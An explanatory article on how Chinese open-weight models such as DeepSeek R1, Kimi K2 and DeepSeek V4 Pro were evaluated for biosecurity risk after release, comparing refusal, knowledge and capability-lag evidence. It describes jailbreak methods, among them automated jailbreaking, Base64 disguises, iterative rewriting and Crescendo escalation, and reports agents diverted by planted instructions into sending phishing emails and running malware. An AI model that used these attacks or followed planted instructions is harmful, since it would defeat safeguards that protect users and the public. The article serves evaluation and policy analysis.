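# Chinese open-weight AI models and the biosecurity evaluations made after their release

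## Open weights, missing pre-release tests and the kinds of biosecurity evidence

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers have released many such models. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, other companies followed, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Most of these models came out without a pre-release weapons assessment, in which the developer tests whether the model helps with biological or chemical weapons and publishes the results before releasing the weights. Government evaluators, rival laboratories, non-profit groups and security firms have tested several of the models after release. Outsiders know about the biological risk largely from these evaluations, each of which measured something narrower than the risk itself.

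A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent its knowledge, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because most developers do not release their training data or training code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. They also describe the benefits of open weights. Organisations with sensitive data can run a model on their own premises, smaller research groups can build on work they could never have paid for, and outside evaluators can examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account of it.

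### Three controls that end with release

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a company that hosts a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its usage policies. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, learned that people had used its model "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported accounts. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system. Requests to a downloaded model never reach the developer, so it cannot detect a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Some indirect signals remain, such as abuse of comparable hosted systems or modified copies posted publicly, but Tse and colleagues concede that these do not fully replace direct monitoring.

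A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but users must choose to install it, and someone who intends to misuse the model has good reason to keep the old one.

Losing the ability to withdraw a model is the most consequential of the three. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that nobody can roll back all existing copies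 of a published model. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

Many developers of open-weight models also run a hosted service, where they keep all three controls. These controls cover only that service, so a finding about the hosted model, with any filters the company has added, may not hold for a copy on someone's own machine.

### Why nobody tests the whole path

The key measure for biosecurity is uplift, the improvement a model gives a person over what they could do with other resources, such as the internet. Ideally an evaluator would measure it across the whole task of making and using a biological weapon. According to Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, getting information from a model is one small step in that task. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test an agent,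 turn it into a weapon and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers along the way. An experiment covering the whole task would produce a biological weapon, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids. An evaluator also cannot simply count dangerous facts, because much of the knowledge involved serves vaccine research as well as attacks.

Evaluators therefore use safe stand-in tasks, which Guerra calls "snapshots", that each cover part of the path. The results are proxy evidence of four kinds, which differ in how closely the tests resemble a person working in a laboratory.

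### Knowledge questions

The cheapest test is an exam in which evaluators ask a model questions on virology, laboratory methods or biosecurity and compare its answers with those of human specialists. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that builds such tests, ran them on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found that the model ranked first or close to first on its question sets and beat every human expert score.

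A high score shows that the model has specialist knowledge and can produce it in answer to a well-formed question, but not that a novice would think of the question, recognise a wrong answer, or have the manual skill to carry out the procedure. Once models outscore the experts, the test is also a poor measure of further improvement.

A low score is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The model may have refused some questions, and if refusals are counted as errors, the score will understate its capability. The test may also have withheld tools that a real user would have. Casper and colleagues report that a model whose developers had kept biological threat material out of its training data could still answer questions on the subject when given a document containing the answer. A poor result on a closed-book test therefore does not show how the same model would perform with a search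 engine.

### Computer-based agent tasks

RAND tested how AI agents handle biological design tools, the specialised programs that scientists use to predict or design proteins. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself and uses software along the way. One part of the evaluation used multiple-choice and open-ended questions about which tool suits which job. Some questions gave no context, while others were built around a specific design scenario. The other part consisted of what RAND calls "toy tasks", in which the models had to navigate a tool's code, identify missing information and perform basic operations.

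A model that succeeds can do some computational work that a person would otherwise need training to do. This is more practical evidence than an exam score because the model must carry out the work as well as recall facts. However, the result covers only work with files and programs, not problems such as cells that fail to grow or reagents that do not arrive. A simplified exercise with a known solution is also easier than an open design problem.

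An agent's failure is hard to interpret because it can result from a lack of biological knowledge, or from running out of time, installing a program wrongly, or working inside poorly built supporting software. The same model may succeed with a better set-up. SecureBio described the agent results for GPT-5.5 as strong but less conclusive than those from its question sets, and the same caution applies to most agent results.

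### Refusal tests

In refusal tests, evaluators send a model requests it should refuse and count how often it does. A good test also includes legitimate requests, because a model that refuses all of biology is useless to biologists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark with both kinds of request, covering three graduated domains of risk. It found very large differences in refusal between models. It also found that a model can become safer without refusing more legitimate work, so developers cannot claim that every safeguard makes a model less useful.

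A high refusal rate shows that the developer trained the model to decline and that the training works on the requests in the test, but it does not measure what the model knows. A low rate shows that users can easily get answers, though these may be wrong or no better than an encyclopedia article. A model that knows little and rarely refuses can therefore be less dangerous than a knowledgeable model that refuses more often.

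### Trials with human participants

Trials come closest to measuring uplift. Researchers divide participants at random into two groups, let one use a model and the other only the internet, and set both the same harmless task, such as planning or carrying out a standard laboratory procedure. The estimate of uplift is the difference between the groups:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

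The meaning of an uplift study's result depends on the comparison group. If that group has only the internet, the result shows how much the model helps beyond a search engine. If it has another AI model, the result shows how much the tested model adds to the help people can already get. This is a step towards measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is available from other models and sources.

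A large difference is strong evidence, stronger than any exam score, that the model helped those people with that task. The result does not necessarily apply to other stages of the path, or to people with more training or time.

A finding of no difference needs the most careful interpretation, because these trials are expensive and often small. Suppose 12 of 40 participants succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +29 points. The difference is not statistically significant, yet the data are compatible with a model that more than doubles the success rate. A null result can also reflect participants who did not know how to use the model well, and it becomes outdated as soon as a better model comes out.

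### Capability tests, safeguard tests and the lower bound

These four kinds of evidence measure either a model's capability, meaning what it knows or can do, or its safeguards, meaning whether it refuses dangerous requests, whatever it knows. Knowledge questions and agent tasks test capability, as do human trials if the model answers freely. Refusal tests measure safeguards. What a test measures depends on its set-up as much as on its questions. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 with the filtering of biological content switched off, so the scores reflect capability and not the strength of OpenAI's filters. With the filters on, the same questions would have measured a mixture of the two.

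Both results matter for a hosted model, because every user has to pass through its safeguards. The safeguard result matters much less for an open-weight model, because removing the safeguards is "pretty trivial and low-cost", according to Guerra, whose team at RAND tested several open-weight models. Her team also found those models quite comparable in capability to the leading closed ones.

Testing whether an unmodified open model refuses dangerous requests gives only a lower bound on how much people can misuse it. People can modify the published weights, and the most harmful version they could produce is at least as harmful as the original. If the original refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests, an attacker can expect help with at least the other five. A modified copy might answer all 100, and then only the quality of its knowledge would limit the harm.

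Evaluation researchers largely agree that testing an open-weight model only as released is not enough to judge its risks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tests which only send prompts and read replies cannot fully evaluate the realistic risks of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI researchers criticise using refusal rates to estimate the harm of an open release, because such tests study only the version that the developer released. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model of equal ability.

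The largest open-weight models need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run and adapt, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. According to the same framework, this offers limited protection because a capable team can do the work once and publish the result for everyone else.

A capability test of the original model gets closer to the worst case than a refusal test does, but neither establishes an upper limit on what the model could do. After release, people can train the model further or connect it to new tools, which can make it more capable than it was when tested.

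### What developers have published

A developer can act on the worst case only if it looks for it before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues examined how far developers do so. They argue that existing evaluation practice grew up around closed models and overlooks risk factors specific to open ones. To fill that gap, they propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, labelled PE1 to PE4, and use them as criteria to assess 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. These results cover evaluation practice for open-weight models in general, so they don't show how many families lacked biology tests.

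A smaller review by Casper and colleagues shows where some Chinese families stand. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, among those that had released foundation models in 2025. They then read the technical documentation of the most downloaded model family from each. Three of the ten came from Chinese companies: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. The reviewers looked for five kinds of safety measure:

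- filtering of harmful training data
- training that makes safeguards harder to remove
- tests of deliberately modified versions
- release in stages
- means of tracing copies

The Qwen3 documentation contained one to three sentences on data filtering and nothing on the other four topics. The documentation of DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five.

Western developers did not do much better. Only OpenAI reported testing a modified version of its model (gpt-oss). Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM reported some data filtering but no such tests. The two reviews reach similar conclusions, though they are not fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both. The gap they describe is a problem with open-weight releases in general more than with Chinese ones in particular.

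Neither review can show that a developer ran no tests. Casper and colleagues say that "no mention" of a measure does not imply that it was absent, and they offer three possible explanations: developers do not use the techniques, they use them without documenting it, or the techniques are not yet good enough to use. A company might also have a defensible reason to keep a biological assessment private, since a detailed account of what a model can do in this field could help someone who wants to cause harm. Anyone can check the public record for a published assessment, but showing that a developer never made one would require evidence from inside the company, such as a statement by the developer. For someone deciding whether to download or host a model, an unpublished assessment looks the same as none, because either way there are no results to examine.

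## DeepSeek R1: a January 2025 release and the outside tests that followed

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The full model has 671 billion parameters and needs powerful servers to run. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on material generated with R1. Anyone could download all of them, and R1's MIT licence allows people to modify and redistribute it.

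*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the weights, describes how DeepSeek trained the model, how the model scored on standard tests and which ideas failed. The test closest to biology was GPQA Diamond, which consists of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. R1 answered 71.5 per cent correctly, compared with 75.7 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 59.1 per cent for DeepSeek's earlier model V3. DeepSeek did not give a separate figure for biology. The score shows that R1 knew a good deal of academic science, but GPQA does not test weapons-related knowledge.

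The January paper has no section on safety. DeepSeek said that the last stage of training rewarded harmless answers, but it published no test of how R1 handled dangerous requests, so readers could not tell whether R1 would refuse to help with a pathogen. The only measured effect of this training was a side effect, a lower score on a set of factual questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7 per cent, below V3, because it refused to answer some of the questions. DeepSeek estimated that R1 would have scored over 70 per cent without the safety training. If DeepSeek tested R1 for help with biological weapons before the release, it did not report the results in the paper.

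### Two security firms report on 31 January

Outside tests of R1 appeared within two weeks of its release. On 31 January, Cisco, an American networking company that also sells AI security products, published results produced with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania (Fortune, 2025). The team used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. It sampled 50 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, and applied an automated jailbreaking program to them.

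R1 blocked none of the 50 prompts, an "attack success rate" of 100 per cent. The rate for o1 was 26 per cent, and the other models ranged from 36 to 96 per cent, according to SecurityWeek.

R1 stood out less than the headline figure suggests. If Cisco used the same 50 requests for every model, the next-worst model, which failed to block 96 per cent of them, blocked only two more than R1. The gap between R1 and o1, which failed to block 13, is far too large to be due to chance. Cisco's data therefore support the claim that R1 resisted jailbreaks much less than o1, but not that it was uniquely weak.

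The test also contained little about biology. One of HarmBench's seven categories includes chemical weapons, and R1 blocked no requests in that category or any other. If the 50 requests were spread evenly over the categories, only about seven would fall into that one, and some or all of those would concern chemistry. Cisco also measured only whether the model blocked a request, not whether its answer was useful.

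Enkrypt AI, a company that sells tools for testing, filtering and monitoring AI systems, announced its results on the same day. The Manila Times ran its press release as *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (2025). Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives the full results, including those for a category called "CBRN". The abbreviation normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but Enkrypt AI used it for graduate-level content on chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. R1 produced such content in response to 13 per cent of the attacks. According to the company, this was 3.5 times the rate for o1 and Claude 3 Opus (implying roughly 4 per cent) and twice the rate for GPT-4o (roughly 6.5 per cent).

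Enkrypt AI did not state how many requests it sent, so readers cannot work out a margin of error. The 13 per cent also combines three subjects, one of which is unrelated to biological or chemical weapons. The firm nevertheless rated R1's CBRN risk as "HIGH", the same label it gave to insecure code, where 78 per cent of attacks succeeded.

The report includes one example from the category, a question about how sulfur mustard (mustard gas) reacts with DNA. In its press release, Enkrypt AI called R1's answer "a clear biosecurity threat". Sulfur mustard is a chemical weapon, not a biological one, and an explanation of how a poison damages cells is ordinary toxicology that does not tell anyone how to make it. Some of the other answers may have been more dangerous, but the firm chose to publish this one. *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), Enkrypt AI's online summary, lists "confabulation", a model's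 tendency to make things up, as "Not Tested", so the results do not show whether R1's answers were correct.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the results. Enkrypt AI recommended that anyone using R1 add continuous testing, filters and monitoring, the kinds of product it sells. This interest is a reason to give more weight to the counts than to labels such as "HIGH", though it does not make the numbers wrong.

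### Amodei's statement about bioweapons information

Neither firm had published a result specifically about biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described one on 5 February in an interview with Jordan Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He said Anthropic runs national security evaluations on AI models, including a test of whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or can't easily find in textbooks. The DeepSeek model, he said, "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

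However, Amodei told ChinaTalk, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," though he thought they might become so later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously.

The two halves of the statement are compatible because "worst" referred to R1's safeguards, while "not literally dangerous" was a judgement about its capability. The test Amodei described does sound like a capability test, since it involves asking the model for information that is hard to find, and his wording suggests that R1 produced some. But he did not say how much, how accurate it was or how it compared with other models' output.

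He gave no method, questions or scores. He also spoke of "the DeepSeek model" without naming a version, although the interview was largely about the release of R1. His claim that the model had no blocks at all is hard to reconcile with Enkrypt AI's result, in which 87 per cent of the attacks produced no CBRN content. Anthropic may have asked different questions or tested a different set-up.

Amodei also had an interest in how people saw DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with it, and he had just published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's releases made controls on chip exports to China more important. In the interview he called for banning sales of another chip, Nvidia's H20, to China. An alarming account of R1 would have helped his case, which makes his statement that current models were not dangerous more credible.

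He did not think the open weights were the main problem. From a security perspective, he considered the difference between open and closed models partly "overblown", because a weak model is of little concern either way and a powerful one should not reach China by theft or by release. On this view, R1's missing safeguards mattered mainly as a sign of how DeepSeek might handle a more capable successor. The argument depends on someone measuring each new model's capabilities before its release, and DeepSeek had published no such measurement for biology.

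### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a much larger evaluation on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested DeepSeek's original R1, an updated version called R1-0528 (later used as a comparison model for OpenAI's gpt-oss), and the newer V3.1. It compared them with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies.

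In the test most relevant to misuse, CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of what NIST calls "overtly malicious requests", compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 would presumably have done no better.

CAISI also found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, diverted agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. This is a serious weakness for a company that uses the model in its products, but it has little bearing on biological weapons, where the concern is a user who intends the harm.

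NIST's summary names no benchmark for biological-weapons capability or for refusals of biology requests. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and NIST singled out software engineering and cyber tasks, of which the best American model solved over 20 per cent more than V3.1. The summary does not break down the 94 per cent by subject, so the figure does not show what share of biology requests R1-0528 would answer. The lack of a biology result does not mean that R1 was safe in this area.

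The comparison with American models also needs care, because NIST's 8 per cent figure describes how they responded as CAISI tested them, and one of them, gpt-oss, is itself an open-weight model that people can modify.

CAISI also had an interest in the result. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, and the evaluation came too late to affect the copies that people already had.

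### DeepSeek's own safety figures

DeepSeek published its first detailed safety results for R1 the same month, in a safety report added to the supplementary material of the revised R1 paper in *Nature*. The company collected some of the comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after R1's release, so the report is a post-release evaluation by the developer.

DeepSeek tested R1 on its own and with the filter from its official service. The filter first checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If a word matches, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks R1's answer against a list of safety standards to determine whether to withdraw it. One standard forbids advice on manufacturing dangerous items and lists weapons, ammunition, drugs and "controlled biochemicals" as examples. The standards contain nothing more specific on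 biological weapons.

For the main test, DeepSeek divided harmful behaviour into 28 types and wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each. It then translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its grades matched human judgement more than 95 per cent of the time in a sample. In a second test, DeepSeek combined the questions with jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232. The table shows the share of answers graded unsafe.

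| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

On plain questions, R1 without the filter was only slightly worse than GPT-4o. With jailbreaks, it gave unsafe answers about 20 times as often as the filtered version. The downloaded weights don't include the filter. DeepSeek recommended that other companies hosting R1 build a similar one, which is sensible advice for a legitimate business but doesn't prevent deliberate misuse.

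DeepSeek attributed the weakness of open models to the lack of a filter when people run them locally, but this cannot fully explain R1's results. V3 had no filter in the same test and gave unsafe answers to 36.4 per cent of the jailbroken questions, less than half of R1's rate. DeepSeek built both models on the same base model, so the difference probably comes from the later training that produced R1.

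Another of DeepSeek's claims holds only for the hosted service. The company wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, a category that includes terrorism and drug manufacturing. With the filter, 6.6 per cent of R1's answers in this category were unsafe, its best result among the four broad categories. Without the filter, the share was 28.9 per cent, its second worst. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no separate result for biological or chemical weapons.

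DeepSeek's figures support the main outside finding that jailbreaks got past the model's own safeguards most of the time, and they are especially persuasive because the company had no reason to make its model look bad. Cisco recorded a jailbreak success rate of 100 per cent for R1, CAISI 94 per cent for R1-0528 and DeepSeek 85.9 per cent for R1 without the filter. The three used different requests and scoring, so the exact order means little. The lower figures for plain questions may also explain why Enkrypt AI reported only 13 per cent in its CBRN category, because the firm described sending malicious questions there and did not mention any of the jailbreaking techniques it used elsewhere in its report.

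The safety report also shows that a general safety score is a poor guide to biological risk, because a model that gives out song lyrics can receive the same score as one that explains how to culture a pathogen. On the HarmBench benchmark, R1 scored 35 per cent for safety without the filter and 89.3 per cent with it. DeepSeek traced the poor result to requests involving intellectual property. For example, R1 would supply the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when the benchmark required a refusal. Cisco drew its 50 requests from HarmBench, so some of R1's failures in Cisco's test may also have involved intellectual property.

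### What readers could conclude in February and October 2025

By mid-February 2025, the evidence suggested that R1's safeguards were weak and that someone running a private copy would meet little resistance. This was enough reason for a company planning to host the model to add a filter. The evidence did not show that R1 could help anyone make a biological weapon. Its GPQA score suggested general scientific knowledge somewhat below o1's, but no published test measured knowledge specific to weapons. Amodei, whose company had run a bioweapons test on a DeepSeek model, did not consider models of that generation dangerous.

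By October, the case that R1's safeguards were weak was much stronger, because a government evaluator and DeepSeek itself had reached similar results with larger tests. DeepSeek had also shown that its filter worked well against the jailbreaks it tried. Readers had learned very little about R1's capabilities, because neither DeepSeek nor the outside testers had published a score for its knowledge of dangerous biology or the results of an uplift trial. The marginal risk from R1 had probably fallen, because stronger models had become available, including DeepSeek's own V3.1.

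DeepSeek has since released more capable models, including V4 Pro, and Amodei's reassurance applied only to the models of early 2025. The refusal results still describe unchanged copies of R1, but they cannot replace tests of later models.

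## Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro: US government evaluations and the missing biology results

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, on 6 November. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI had published its first report on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and it evaluated both K2 Thinking and V4 Pro within weeks of their release. Both evaluations covered general science, but neither included a published test of biological misuse. CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro trails the leading American models by about eight months. Readers could easily mistake that figure for an estimate of the model's biological capability.

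### Moonshot's safety test of Kimi K2

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), unlike DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, has a safety section, which lists chemical and biological weapons among its topics. Moonshot used Promptfoo, a program that writes hostile prompts and analyses the answers, and human reviewers helped judge the results. The company tested three other open-weight models the same way.

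The weapons prompts belonged to a group called "Criminal", which covered 11 topics, including cybercrime, illegal drugs, violent crime and copyright violations. Moonshot sent some prompts in plain form and disguised others, for example by encoding the text in Base64. In an iterative jailbreak, the program rewrites a prompt until it works or the program stops. In a "Crescendo" attack, the program starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. The table shows the share of tests in the whole Criminal group that each model passed, rounded to the nearest per cent.

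| Attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 100% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Base64 | 97% | 89% | 85% | 98% |
| Prompt injection | 76% | 92% | 70% | 98% |
| Iterative jailbreak | 58% | 21% | 26% | 53% |
| Crescendo | 56% | 32% | 42% | 59% |

Moonshot published no separate figure for chemical and biological weapons, and one cannot be calculated from the group figures. The company wrote three prompts per topic for each attack, or six where the topic worked in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2's percentages for the four disguised attacks are consistent with 66 prompts per attack, six for each of the 11 topics. Under the iterative jailbreak, Kimi K2 therefore passed 38 tests and failed 28, but it could have passed or failed all six on chemical and biological weapons.

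A separate figure would also have been weak evidence, because even six passes out of six would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate above 40 per cent. Moonshot also warned that some prompts may lose their meaning after several rounds of rewriting, so a model can pass a test because the prompt no longer contains a dangerous request.

Moonshot tested Kimi K2's safeguards, but did not measure whether the model knew anything useful to someone making a weapon, or whether the answers that failed were correct. The test also may not count as a pre-release weapons assessment, because Moonshot finished the technical report after people had begun using the model. The report cites a public ranking of 17 July 2025 based on more than 3,000 user votes. The results apply to the version without extended reasoning, and K2 Thinking could behave differently.

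### CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking

CAISI published its evaluation of K2 Thinking on 12 December 2025 and updated it in January. It tested the model on eight benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

K2 Thinking scored 83.8 per cent on GPQA, the set of doctoral-level science questions on which DeepSeek had also reported R1's results. GPT-5 scored 86.9 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 78.8 per cent. The gap with GPT-5 was much wider on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where K2 Thinking solved 40.0 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent.

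CAISI also measured political censorship and adoption. K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English. A month after release, the model had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same stage. These results help companies decide whether to build on the model, but CAISI listed no test of whether K2 Thinking would answer dangerous biology questions or how well it could answer them. Its GPQA score, like R1's, cannot substitute for such tests.

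### V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, making it much larger than R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, describes tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, search, Chinese writing and office work. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trailed the leading models in reasoning by about three to six months. The report's table of contents lists no section on safety or weapons.

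CAISI published a less favourable estimate on 1 May 2026. It ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: the four domains it had used for K2 Thinking, plus abstract reasoning. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

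CAISI's estimate is worth taking seriously. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so their questions were less likely to be in V4 Pro's training data. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to have lowered the model's scores. V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's set mainly because it included hard tasks in abstract reasoning, software engineering and cyber for which DeepSeek had not reported results.

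### How CAISI turns scores into a lag

A capability lag is the number of months by which a model trails the leading models on a set of tests. To calculate it, CAISI gives each model a single rating, using an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a record of which students answered which questions correctly. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

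The formula is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model completes a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma) converts the difference between the two into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. The chance approaches 100 per cent as ability rises further above difficulty, and zero as it falls further below.

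A model's odds on a task are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. The formula implies that if one model has a higher rating than another, its odds are better by the same factor on every task, whether the task is a hacking exercise or a chemistry problem. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead makes the odds ten times better.

CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, at 1260. The gap is 460 points:

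10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task should therefore be about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the factor could plausibly be from about 11 to 18.

CAISI converts ratings into months by plotting them against release dates and drawing one trend line for the leading American models and another for the leading Chinese ones. The American line has tended to be about eight months ahead.

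### Why the lag does not carry over to biology

The gap between the two models varies by benchmark. The table gives CAISI's scores on six of the nine benchmarks and the ratio of the two models' odds, calculated from the rounded scores. It omits the three mathematics benchmarks because both models scored 96 per cent or more on them, and at that level a difference of one or two questions changes the ratio greatly.

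| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 79% | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 96% | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 81% | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% | 4.4 |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 78% | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 71% | 5.2 |

If the factor of 14 applied directly to the FrontierScience average, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 98 per cent. It scored 79 per cent.

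However, the comparison is rough, and part of the discrepancy comes from the arithmetic. The factor of 14 applies to single tasks, whereas a benchmark score is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose both models can solve 70 of 100 questions and neither can solve another 20. Even if the stronger model solves all the remaining 10 and the weaker model none, the scores are 80 and 70 per cent, and the ratio of odds is only 1.7. No benchmark in the table reaches a ratio of 14, even those where V4 Pro did badly. The ratios for science are lower than those for cyber and abstract reasoning, which suggests a smaller gap, but they cannot be reliably converted into a lag in months.

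CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the same science scores with margins of error. On FrontierScience, V4 Pro scored 73.5 per cent, plus or minus 3.1 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0, plus or minus 2.9. The 5.5-point difference could be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, using the unrounded scores reduces the odds ratio from 2.7 to 2.3.

A comparison with Opus 4.6 avoids some of these problems. CAISI rated Opus 4.6 at 999, almost 200 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task should be about three times V4 Pro's. On FrontierScience, however, it scored 72 per cent, two percentage points below V4 Pro. That difference means little, but Opus 4.6 didn't have the large lead that the ratings imply. A single rating evidently doesn't capture real differences in what the models are good at.

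There are also doubts about the method itself. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which the standard tools were made. The abilities of AI models may also fall into clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. CAISI's ratings are based on 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI chose the version of the method that gives each model one ability score because it was the simplest and predicted results well. That is reasonable for an overall ranking, but a single score cannot show that a model is strong in biology and weak in hacking.

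The science domain counts for only a fifth of the overall rating. Both of its benchmarks combine biology with physics and chemistry, and CAISI published no separate biology score. CAISI said in its GLM-5.2 report that it ran only the short-answer Olympiad part of FrontierScience, not the open-ended research problems. Neither benchmark tests practical laboratory skills.

V4 Pro's lag in biology relevant to weapons could therefore be shorter or longer than eight months. A shorter lag would matter more, because a government that planned around eight months would have less time to prepare than it thought. A lag also doesn't show that a model is safe. If the leading models became able to give dangerous help a year ago, a model eight months behind them can give it too. Finding out whether V4 Pro can give such help requires a direct test of biological capability, and its published biology scores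 come from other evaluators.

### The British estimate for cyber

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed on cyber tasks like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

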